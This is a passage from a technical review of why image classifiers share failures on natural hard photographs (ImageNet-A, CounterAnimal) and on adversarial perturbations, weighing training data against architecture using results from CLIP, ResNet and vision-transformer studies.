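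Adversarial training can also do harm for reasons unrelated to the features it removes. In *Double Visual Defense* (2025), two versions of CLIP lost about 50 and 45 percentage points on ImageNet-A after a short round of adversarial training. They also lost about 30 points on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects in random positions against random backgrounds. *Double Visual Defense* attributes these losses to the narrow data used in that round, which made the models overfit to ImageNet. A version of CLIP trained adversarially on more varied data did much better across the paper's tests.

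### Photographs that only the robust model gets right

Average accuracy could hide a group of photographs on which non-robust features do mislead a standard model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for such a group among ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, with no filtering for difficulty. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained against perturbations of l2 size 1, and sorted the images by which model was right:

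| | Robust model right | Robust model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model right | 33,071 (66.1%) | 5,002 (10.0%) |
| Standard model wrong | 2,140 (4.3%) | 9,787 (19.6%) |

Zhang and colleagues call the 2,140 images that only the robust model gets right "jammed". They attribute the standard model's errors on these photographs to non-robust patterns that point to the wrong class and override the visible evidence for the right one. On the 5,002 images that only the standard model gets right, non-robust patterns would instead be a useful shortcut. When the researchers repeated the comparison with 17 robust models from five architectures, the jammed share was always between 3.1% and 5.3%.

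They then altered the images and gave them to the standard model again:

1. They applied a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies. With a cutoff of 50 waves across the picture, the standard model classified 31.8% of the jammed images correctly, up from zero by definition. On the images that both models had got right, its accuracy fell from 100% to 85.1%. With a stricter cutoff of 30, its accuracy on the images that only it had got right fell from 100% to 23.7%.
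2. They cropped the edges and enlarged the rest. Accuracy rose on the jammed images and fell on those that only the standard model had got right.
3. They combined the high frequencies of a jammed image with the low frequencies of an image that both models had got right. If the high frequencies carried the wrong answer, the mixed image should often receive the same wrong label as the jammed one. This happened in 0.17% of random pairs.

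As a check on the third experiment, the researchers took jammed images apart and reassembled them unchanged. The standard model gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, so the procedure did not destroy the effect.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the harmful patterns work only when fine detail lines up with the picture it came from. They call this "spectral-spatial locking", and it would explain why removing the fine detail helps and why moving it to another picture has almost no effect.

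### Would any change rescue a jammed image?

The standard model is wrong on every jammed image because Zhang and colleagues selected the images that way. If many of them are borderline cases, almost any alteration will turn some of the errors into correct answers. The same alteration will turn some borderline correct answers into errors, as happened with the images that only the standard model had got right. Both changes would occur even if non-robust features played no part.

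A small crop has nearly as large an effect as the filter. When Zhang and colleagues removed 2% of the image at the edges and recomputed the groups, 738 of the 2,140 jammed images (34%) left the jammed group and 873 others entered it. Some left because the robust model became wrong, not because the standard model became right. The standard model also classified some jammed images correctly when they painted over a 2% border instead of cropping it. Painting the border doesn't change the fine detail in the rest of the picture, so the standard model can recover without the removal of high frequencies.

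The obvious control, which Zhang and colleagues do not report, is to replace the robust model with a second standard ResNet-50 that has different starting weights. It would also get some images right that the first gets wrong, and the same filter could show how many of those recover. If about 32% did, the recovery would have nothing to do with robustness. If far fewer did, fine detail would be a likely cause of the jammed failures.

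Earlier results suggest that the size of the jammed group isn't unusual. Exactly one of the two ResNet-50s is right on 14.3% of images, compared with 15% for an average pair of the 66 classifiers that Mania and colleagues studied. The ResNet-50s' Cohen's kappa of about 0.64 is also close to the older average of 0.6. So the robust model differs from the standard one about as much as ordinary ImageNet classifiers differ from one another, although two ResNet-50s with the same training would probably agree more.

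Different architectures have largely different jammed images. Zhang and colleagues measure the overlap between two groups by dividing the number of images in both by the number in either. Between architectures, it was typically below 0.15. At 0.15, two sets of 2,200 images would share about 570, or a quarter of each. Two random sets of that size from 50,000 images would share about 97, an overlap of 0.02. An overlap of 0.15 is therefore low but well above chance. But borderline images are more likely than others to end up in any such group, so the excess need not come from a shared misleading pattern.

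Within one architecture, the overlap was between 0.40 and 0.47 when only the strength of adversarial training changed. But some overlap is expected by chance, because both groups come from the mistakes of the same standard model. The standard ResNet-50 makes 11,927 mistakes, and random groups of the same sizes drawn from these would overlap by about 0.09.

The result of the mixing experiment is also hard to interpret. The new low frequencies came from photographs that both models classify correctly, so they probably contained strong evidence for their own class. High frequencies from an ordinary, correctly classified photograph might fail to transfer their label just as often. Without that comparison, the 0.17% result shows that the fine detail of a jammed image does not work as a perturbation on other photographs, but it does not show that the detail must line up with its original picture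 to cause errors.

If non-robust patterns cause these failures, they behave differently from the patterns that make crafted perturbations transfer. Ordinary PGD perturbations mostly still work after random flips, crops and small rotations, while perturbations that fool only one network mostly do not. Jammed images often stop fooling the model after a slight crop and differ between architectures, so they look more like the perturbations specific to one network. The comparison is loose because PGD pushes an image far past the decision boundary, and unaltered photographs have not been pushed this way.

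The robust model is also an imperfect guide to what a picture shows. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people which of the two answers was right. Each classifier agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures designed to make it disagree with another. The average had to be 50%, because each person's choice always matched one of the two classifiers. The figures therefore show only that none of the four was much closer to people than the rest.

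A better measure comes from 17 other robust models that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Robust models thus share some of people's judgments but differ on many others. When a robust model classifies a photograph correctly and a standard one doesn't, the robust model may have used features that people use, or it may have used different superficial patterns that happened to work.

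The robust ResNet-50 depends much less on non-robust features than the standard model does, yet it repeats 82% of the standard model's mistakes. Even if non-robust features caused all of the other 18%, most of the mistakes would remain. Some of the repeated mistakes come from bad labels, and the robust model may make others for different reasons than the standard model does, so non-robust features could have caused more than 18%.

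### Background, clutter, colour and texture

Hendrycks and colleagues looked at tens of thousands of candidate photographs for ImageNet-A and described several kinds of failure. Some failures involve the background or nearby objects, because networks associate wood with nails, snow with shovels, hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. Networks also overgeneralise from single visible traits, predicting "harvestman" (a long-legged relative of spiders) from thin radiating lines, or "tricycle" from bicycles and circles. Colour and texture can mislead them too. One network labelled a picture "banana" with high confidence but classified it correctly when the researchers changed the colours. The researchers observed these failures but did not count how often each kind occurs.

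To measure the role of the background, Li and colleagues first compared photographs of stingrays and red foxes in ImageNet with those in ImageNet-A. In ImageNet-A, the animals often took up less of the picture, had more clutter around them or were in unusual places, such as a stingray on the shore. They then applied Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions most important to a network's answer, to 100 random ImageNet-A photographs. For about 70% of the photographs that the network got wrong, the highlighted regions did not touch the object.

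The next step was to remove the background. Volunteers drew a box around the object in almost every photograph, and Li and colleagues gave only the contents of the box to each model:

| Model | Whole photograph | Object only |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 34.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7% | 59.6% |

Cropping also enlarges the object, which could raise accuracy by itself. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues repeated the test with ResNet-50 while keeping each object at roughly its original size. Accuracy was then 16.9%, so about two thirds of the gain came from removing the background and the rest from enlarging the object.

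The selection problem that affects the jammed images is much less serious for ImageNet-A. The original ResNet-50 scores 0% because it was used to filter the photographs, but a newly trained ResNet-50 gets only about 2% right, so luck explains little of the rise to 16.9%. The other models, which were not used in the filtering, also gained between 11 and 29 points. The filter tested ten crops of each photograph, so shifting the frame slightly seldom corrects the prediction on an ImageNet-A photograph, whereas it changes the status of about a third of the jammed images.

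A newer analysis suggests how the background can overrule an object that the network has recognized. Many classifiers divide the image into a grid of cells, compute features for each cell and average them before choosing a class. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, points out that the score for a class is then just the average of the scores that each cell would give it:

$$z_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_{k,i}$$

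Here *z*ₖ is the score of class *k* for the whole image, *N* is the number of cells and *Z*ₖ,ᵢ is the score of that class in cell *i*. Suppose an object fills five of 49 cells, and in each of these the right class scores 8 points more than a wrong one, a total of 40. If the wrong class scores 1 point more in each of the other 44 cells, it wins by 44 to 40.

On ImageNet-A, Karjauv found that a ResNet-50 classified 7.2% of the photographs correctly but predicted the right class in at least one cell for 38.9%. For MaxViT, which combines convolutions with the transformer design, the figures were 23.3% and 56.9%. In many failures, therefore, some cells contain evidence for the right class, but averaging across cells obscures it. The per-cell figures use a lenient standard, because one correct cell among dozens is enough and the network cannot identify which cell is correct. For most of the photographs,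 the ResNet-50 did not predict the right class in any cell.

The background explains only some of the failures. Li and colleagues also made a set of 3,286 ImageNet-A photographs, cropped so that the object filled a typical share of the picture. They left out very small objects and any that ResNet-50 recognized once the background was gone. Their best model classified 49.6% of the set correctly, while two trained people scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600. The remaining failures seemed to involve unusual shapes, partly hidden objects and misleading textures, such as a butterfly behind gauze that a network labelled "apron". Pictures that both people got wrong also tended to be harder for the models, so some of the difficulty is in the photographs.

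*Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) describes a set of photographs that fool object detectors, which learn where an object is as well as what it is. When the researchers replaced everything around a detected object with a new background, the model's confidence hardly changed, so they attribute the failures to what is inside the box the detector draws. This fits with Li and colleagues' results, where detectors did better than classifiers on ImageNet-A but still got about half or more of the photographs wrong.

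### Visible cues and non-robust features

A cue is non-robust if a small change to the image can reverse it, whether or not the cue is a good reason for the answer. Snow is a bad reason to answer "shovel", but it fills much of the picture, and an attacker who can change each pixel value by only 4 levels can't remove it. Snow can therefore be what Ilyas and colleagues call a robustly useful feature. The high-frequency patterns that look grey to people are closer to non-robust features, because they are so faint that a small perturbation could erase or reverse them.

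This distinction explains why adversarial training can protect a model against perturbations without helping it on ImageNet-A. The training penalizes the model for using faint patterns, but snow still predicts shovels in the perturbed training photographs. The robust model may depend on snow even more, since it has fewer other patterns to use. The superposition account also implies that perturbations and hard photographs usually fool networks for different reasons.

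Texture is harder to classify as robust or non-robust. People can see fur, gauze or the pattern on a dragonfly's wing, but a network may recognize them by fine details that a small perturbation can change. Springer and colleagues suggested that many non-robust features may be small parts of visible things. The same may be true of backgrounds. A standard network could detect real snow by its fine grain, and an attacker could then hide the snow from the network while people still see it. The pattern the network uses to detect snow would be non-robust, but the mistake on an unaltered photograph would still come from associating snow with shovels.

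For the same reason, the low-pass filter in Zhang and colleagues' experiment can't separate the two kinds of cue. It removes patterns too faint for people to notice, but it also blurs grass, fur and the outlines of background objects. If a model classifies a jammed image correctly after filtering, the filter may have removed either kind of cue.

A more direct test would use Ilyas and colleagues' method to rebuild hard photographs without non-robust features, the ones a small perturbation can change, and then give them to a standard model trained on ordinary pictures. Researchers would also need to rebuild photographs that the model gets right, to measure how much the procedure lowers accuracy, and borderline mistakes chosen without using a robust model, to measure how often any change to the image corrects an answer. If rebuilding corrected the model's answers much more often on the hard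 photographs than on the borderline mistakes, non-robust features would be a likely cause of the original failures.

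## Do shared failures come from the training data or from the architecture?

For photographs, the training data seems to matter more than the architecture. A model trained on web images can match an ImageNet classifier in architecture and ordinary accuracy and still recognize four times as many ImageNet-A photographs. The evidence on perturbations is mixed. They usually transfer less between models trained on different images, but transfer also falls sharply between different architectures trained on the same images. Many studies changed data, architecture and training method together, so we can't tell from them which one mattered.

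### A ResNet-50 with different training data

Hendrycks and colleagues kept the ResNet-50 design and varied the photographs it learned from:

| Training | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 2.17% |
| Places365, then ImageNet | 1.56% |
| ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet | 11.41% |
| ImageNet, then 80% of ImageNet-A (tested on the other 20%) | Below 2% |

Places365 is a collection of scene images. Earlier research suggested that networks trained on it develop more detectors for objects and fewer for textures, so their mistakes might differ from those of ImageNet classifiers. If so, the difference did not help here. ImageNet-21K is the full ImageNet collection, with about 21,000 classes.

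In the last experiment, the network learned from about 6,000 ImageNet-A photographs and then recognized fewer than 30 of the other 1,500. Perhaps the photographs fool it for so many different reasons that learning some of them helps little with the rest. But 30 training photographs per class may also be too few.

Changing the architecture helped more. Without extra data, Res2Net-50 reached 14.6% accuracy and Res2Net-152 reached 22.4%. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore considered architecture the more promising route. However, Res2Net-50 beat the ResNet-50 trained with ImageNet-21K by only about 3 points. Both networks trained on extra data also finished their training on ordinary ImageNet, which may have undone part of the benefit. The experiments therefore measure the effect of adding data before ImageNet and don't test what happens when other data replaces it.

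### The same photographs with captions and with labels

CLIP allows a better test because it needs no training on ImageNet. OpenAI trained the original CLIP models on 400 million web images with accompanying text. On ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected in nearly the same way as ImageNet's, they lost about 6 percentage points of accuracy, while most ImageNet classifiers lost about 12. The smaller drop could have come from the number or kind of images, the captions, the written class names used in testing, or the contrastive loss. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these possible causes in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

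They used a measure called effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\left(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\right)$$

Here β is the accuracy expected on the new test set from an ImageNet classifier that is as accurate as model *f* on ordinary ImageNet images. If ImageNet classifiers with 75% accuracy on ordinary images usually score 63% on the new set, and *f* also has 75% but scores 69%, its effective robustness is 6 points. The measure separates a real change in behaviour from a general gain in accuracy.

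To test the captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. They then trained a ResNet-50 on these photographs in two ways, with the captions and with the usual labels:

| Training | Ordinary ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 31.5% | 9.1% | 10.9% | 3.0% |
| Labels | 48.7% | 15.8% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
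| Labels, 40% of the photographs | 33.8% | 7.9% | 13.0% | 2.8% |

The last row is the fairest test of the captions, because the two models are about equally accurate on ordinary images. The caption model did slightly better on ObjectNet and slightly worse on ImageNet-R. Starting with the text encoder from OpenAI's trained CLIP raised accuracy but not effective robustness. All three ImageNet-A scores are too low to be very informative by themselves.

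The second experiment used different photographs, 15 million captioned pictures from Flickr. A CLIP model trained on them scored 37.9% on ImageNet and 19.9% on average on the other test sets. Fang and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on the same pictures without a language model. It learned first from the images alone, then from 1.7 million of them whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% and 18.8%. Both networks had more effective robustness than ImageNet classifiers, and by similar amounts, so the advantage came from the photographs and hardly depended on the captions.

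Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the kind of images it learns from. They cite earlier work showing that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but not effective robustness, and that CLIP's architecture and size made no difference to its effective robustness. As a partial exception, masked image modelling on ImageNet alone gave a network some effective robustness, for reasons they could not identify.

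### Applying the result to ImageNet-A

Fang and colleagues left ImageNet-A out of several graphs because adversarial filtering bends the usual relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the other test set. Weaker ImageNet classifiers score close to zero on ImageNet-A, and scores begin to climb only for models better than ResNet-50. This bend is a sign that the models share mistakes, and a model that had learned something different should not follow it.

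Models trained on web images do not follow this pattern. The base-size SigLIP and a base-size vision transformer trained on ImageNet have similar architectures and are about equally accurate on ordinary images, but SigLIP recognizes 45% of ImageNet-A and the ImageNet-trained model only 11%. Architecture can't explain much of this difference. The models also differ in training method, but Fang and colleagues' results suggest that the method matters less than the data.

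Web models might also do well because their training data contained images much like the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They took 200 million web images, removed those closest to the test sets until the rest were no more similar to the test images than ImageNet's training photographs are, and retrained a CLIP model on what remained. Accuracy fell most on sketches, by 11% of its original value, and next most on ImageNet-R, by 6%. It fell less on ImageNet-A, so close matches explain little of CLIP's advantage there.

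The variety of the data seems to matter more. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 on controlled mixtures of photographs and other styles of picture. More varied mixtures made the models better at classifying pictures in styles missing from their training. Clip art and paintings helped a model recognize sketches, while infographics and quick doodles hardly helped. These experiments measured accuracy on drawings, not on hard photographs.

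### Which mistakes change?

In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) studied the mistakes of 82 models. They paired a ResNet-50 with other models of similar accuracy (74% to 78%) and counted the photographs that only one model in each pair got right. At this accuracy, each 5-percentage-point increase in the share of such photographs lowers the transfer rate, the share of one model's mistakes that the other also makes, by about 10 points.

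Training on a different dataset made the most difference, followed by changing the training objective, the architecture and the training settings. Changing only the starting weights made the least difference. The kinds of mistakes also changed. A small CLIP model did better than the ResNet-50 on human-made objects and worse on animals and other natural subjects. An EfficientNet, which had a different architecture but was trained on the same data as the ResNet-50, did not specialise in this way.

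This is the most direct evidence that data affects shared failures on photographs more than architecture does. But it does not isolate the effect of data, because the models whose mistakes differed most from the ResNet-50's were usually trained on a different dataset with a different objective, and some also had a different architecture.

Training on captions can also introduce new mistakes. *From What to How* (2025) identified more than 220 cases in which CLIP responded strongly to the wrong thing. Some involved ambiguous names, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine, and others involved words written in the picture. CLIP was less affected than linear classifiers by misleading visual associations, but much more affected by ambiguous names and written words. These mistakes come from learning to match pictures with text, so changing the images alone would not necessarily remove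 them.

### Photographs that mislead CLIP

ImageNet-A tests whether an ImageNet classifier's failures carry over to web-trained models. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested the opposite direction in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They built CounterAnimal from iNaturalist photographs in four steps:

1. Download 300 to 800 recent photographs of each of many ImageNet animals.
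2. Remove photographs that are unclear, wrongly labelled or show the animal too small or mostly hidden.
3. Label each background by hand, for example as snow, grass or water.
4. Run one CLIP model and keep the animals for which its accuracy differs by more than 5% between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy becomes the easy group and the one with the lowest becomes the hard group.

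The final set has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The source model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. Unlike ImageNet-A, the hard group includes photographs that the source model gets right, so the useful measure is the drop from easy to hard, not a transfer rate:

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
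| CLIP ViT-B/32 (source) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| VGG-11 | ImageNet | 73.4% | 56.1% | 17.3 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
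| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |

(B and L stand for base and large, and the last number is the width of each image patch in pixels. LAION-400M and DFN-2B are collections of captioned web images, the second more strictly filtered.)

Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that CounterAnimal captures associations that CLIP models in general learn and that have limited influence on ImageNet models. ImageNet models generally lose less accuracy than CLIP models, but every one of them loses between 8 and 20 points. The best comparison is between the two ViT-B/16 models that score 85.0% on the easy group, one trained on DFN-2B and the other on ImageNet. The DFN-2B model drops 14.4 points and the ImageNet model drops 10.0, about two thirds as much. VGG-11 drops slightly more than an equally accurate CLIP model trained on OpenAI's data. Much of what makes these photographs hard for CLIP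 therefore makes them hard for ImageNet models too.

Changing the network affected the drop at least as much as changing the web data. Among CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, a larger version of the source model's data, the drop shrank from 24.2 points for ViT-B/32 to 10.6 for the largest network. Among ViT-L/14 models with different training data, the drop ranged from 9.4 to 17.6 points. More data of the same kind made little difference, since ViT-B/16 dropped by 20.9 points with LAION-400M and by 20.0 with LAION-2B. This doesn't necessarily contradict Fang and colleagues, because the larger networks were also more accurate in general, and effective robustness discounts gains explained by general accuracy.

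The background may not be the main cause of these failures either. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) classified the animals with their backgrounds masked, and the drops of about 10 and 6 points for two of the stronger CLIP models hardly changed. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes CounterAnimal failures mainly to differences in viewpoint and size and to confusion between similar animals. Photographs from unusual viewpoints could be hard for any model that had seen few of them, which would explain why ImageNet classifiers also do worse on the hard group, even though it wasn't chosen to fool them.

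### Perturbations across training sets

An experiment has to vary the training data and the architecture separately to tell their effects apart. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) proposed a testbed for this, and *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) applies the idea to programs that detect faked images. Szegedy and colleagues had already run a small version with their two halves of MNIST. They trained three simple networks without convolutions. Two had different layer sizes and were trained on the same half. The third had the same layer sizes as one of these and was trained on the other half.

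For each network, they computed the smallest perturbations that fooled it on every test digit and tried them on the other two. They then repeated the test with the perturbations enlarged to a root mean square change of 0.1, or about 26 brightness levels. The two numbers in each cell are the other network's error rates in the two directions:

| Difference between the networks | Smallest perturbations | Enlarged perturbations |
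|---|---|---|
| Layer sizes | 26.2%, 6.3% | 98%, 96% |
| Training digits | 5.9%, 8.2% | 43%, 27% |
| Both | 5.1%, 8.2% | 22%, 50% |
| Random noise of similar size | 2.2% to 2.6% | 2.6% to 2.8% |

With enlarged perturbations, changing the training digits reduced transfer much more than changing the layer sizes did. This is surprising if the simplest version of the shared-feature account is right, because both halves of the training digits came from one collection and should contain the same brittle patterns. Part of the weakness apparently depended on the particular digits each network was trained on. But error rates of 27% and 43% are still far above those for random noise, so another part was common to both halves. The study used only three networks, and changing layer sizes is minor compared with switching from a ResNet to a vision transformer.

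Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) varied the overlap in finer steps in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*. The source and target always had the same architecture and equally large training sets, but shared between 0% and 100% of their training images within the classes they had in common. They also shared anywhere from a few of their classes to all of them. The researchers measured how much the perturbations reduced the target's accuracy on the shared classes, then calculated how this correlated with each kind of overlap:

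| Dataset | Correlation with shared images | Correlation with shared classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.82 | 0.22 |

On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, perturbations transferred better when the models had more training images in common. On CIFAR-10 the relationship was reversed, and the researchers had no explanation. Results varied widely between runs when the models shared few classes. PGD may have relied on classes that only the source model had learned, so the researchers also tried an attack that randomly hid some of the source model's classes at each step. With this attack, the number of shared classes hardly mattered on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, and sharing more images made the attack more successful.

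However, the models in each of these experiments learned from parts of one dataset, so they could have learned the same patterns even from different images. *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020) compared separate datasets, though of sensor signals rather than images. Perturbations transferred very well between different kinds of model trained on one dataset and poorly between models trained on different datasets. The researchers attribute this to non-robust features that models share only when their training data are similar. The result fits that explanation, but two datasets can also differ in ways unrelated to non-robust features.

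### Perturbations between architectures with the same data

Sharing all the training data does not guarantee transfer, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with their marked digits and Hwang and colleagues with their 69 ImageNet classifiers. The latest results show that architecture also matters. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports much stronger transfer among ResNets than to other designs. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) tested models that compare satellite pictures of the same place taken at different times. Most perturbations lost more than half their effect on another model. Transfer was highest, at 26.6%, between two models with the same encoder (the part of the network that extracts features from a picture), but it was 12.8% in the opposite direction. Models with the same encoder often start from the same pre-trained weights,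 so they may also share earlier training data.

Weak attacks make architecture look more important than it is. In one benchmark, the strongest attacks transferred well even from a ResNet-50 to vision transformers. Shared failures could therefore come from the training data, but the benchmark can't prove this because all its models were trained on ImageNet.

### Comparing the two kinds of failure

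In their study of photographs, Fang and colleagues replaced ImageNet with a different kind of image collection, which tests whether models share failures because their data contain the same patterns. In the perturbation studies, Szegedy and colleagues and Richards and colleagues mostly replaced some images with others from the same collection, which tests whether the failures depend on individual training images. Transfer between two halves of MNIST therefore can't show how well perturbations would transfer from an ImageNet classifier to a model trained on web images.

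Mahmood and colleagues found that perturbations generated using a ResNet-50 transferred less often to BiT-50 than to ResNet-152. BiT-50's larger training set could explain this, but so could its architecture, which differs from that of an ordinary ResNet.

A more informative test would use an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 as the source and two other ViT-B/16s as targets, one trained on ImageNet from different starting weights and one trained on web images. Researchers could test each target on the source's perturbations and on the photographs the source misclassifies. They would need to train the web model on class labels, as Fang and colleagues' second network was in its final stage, because perturbations also transfer poorly between models with different training objectives. If web data reduced the transfer of photographs but not of perturbations, the two kinds of failure would probably have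 different causes.
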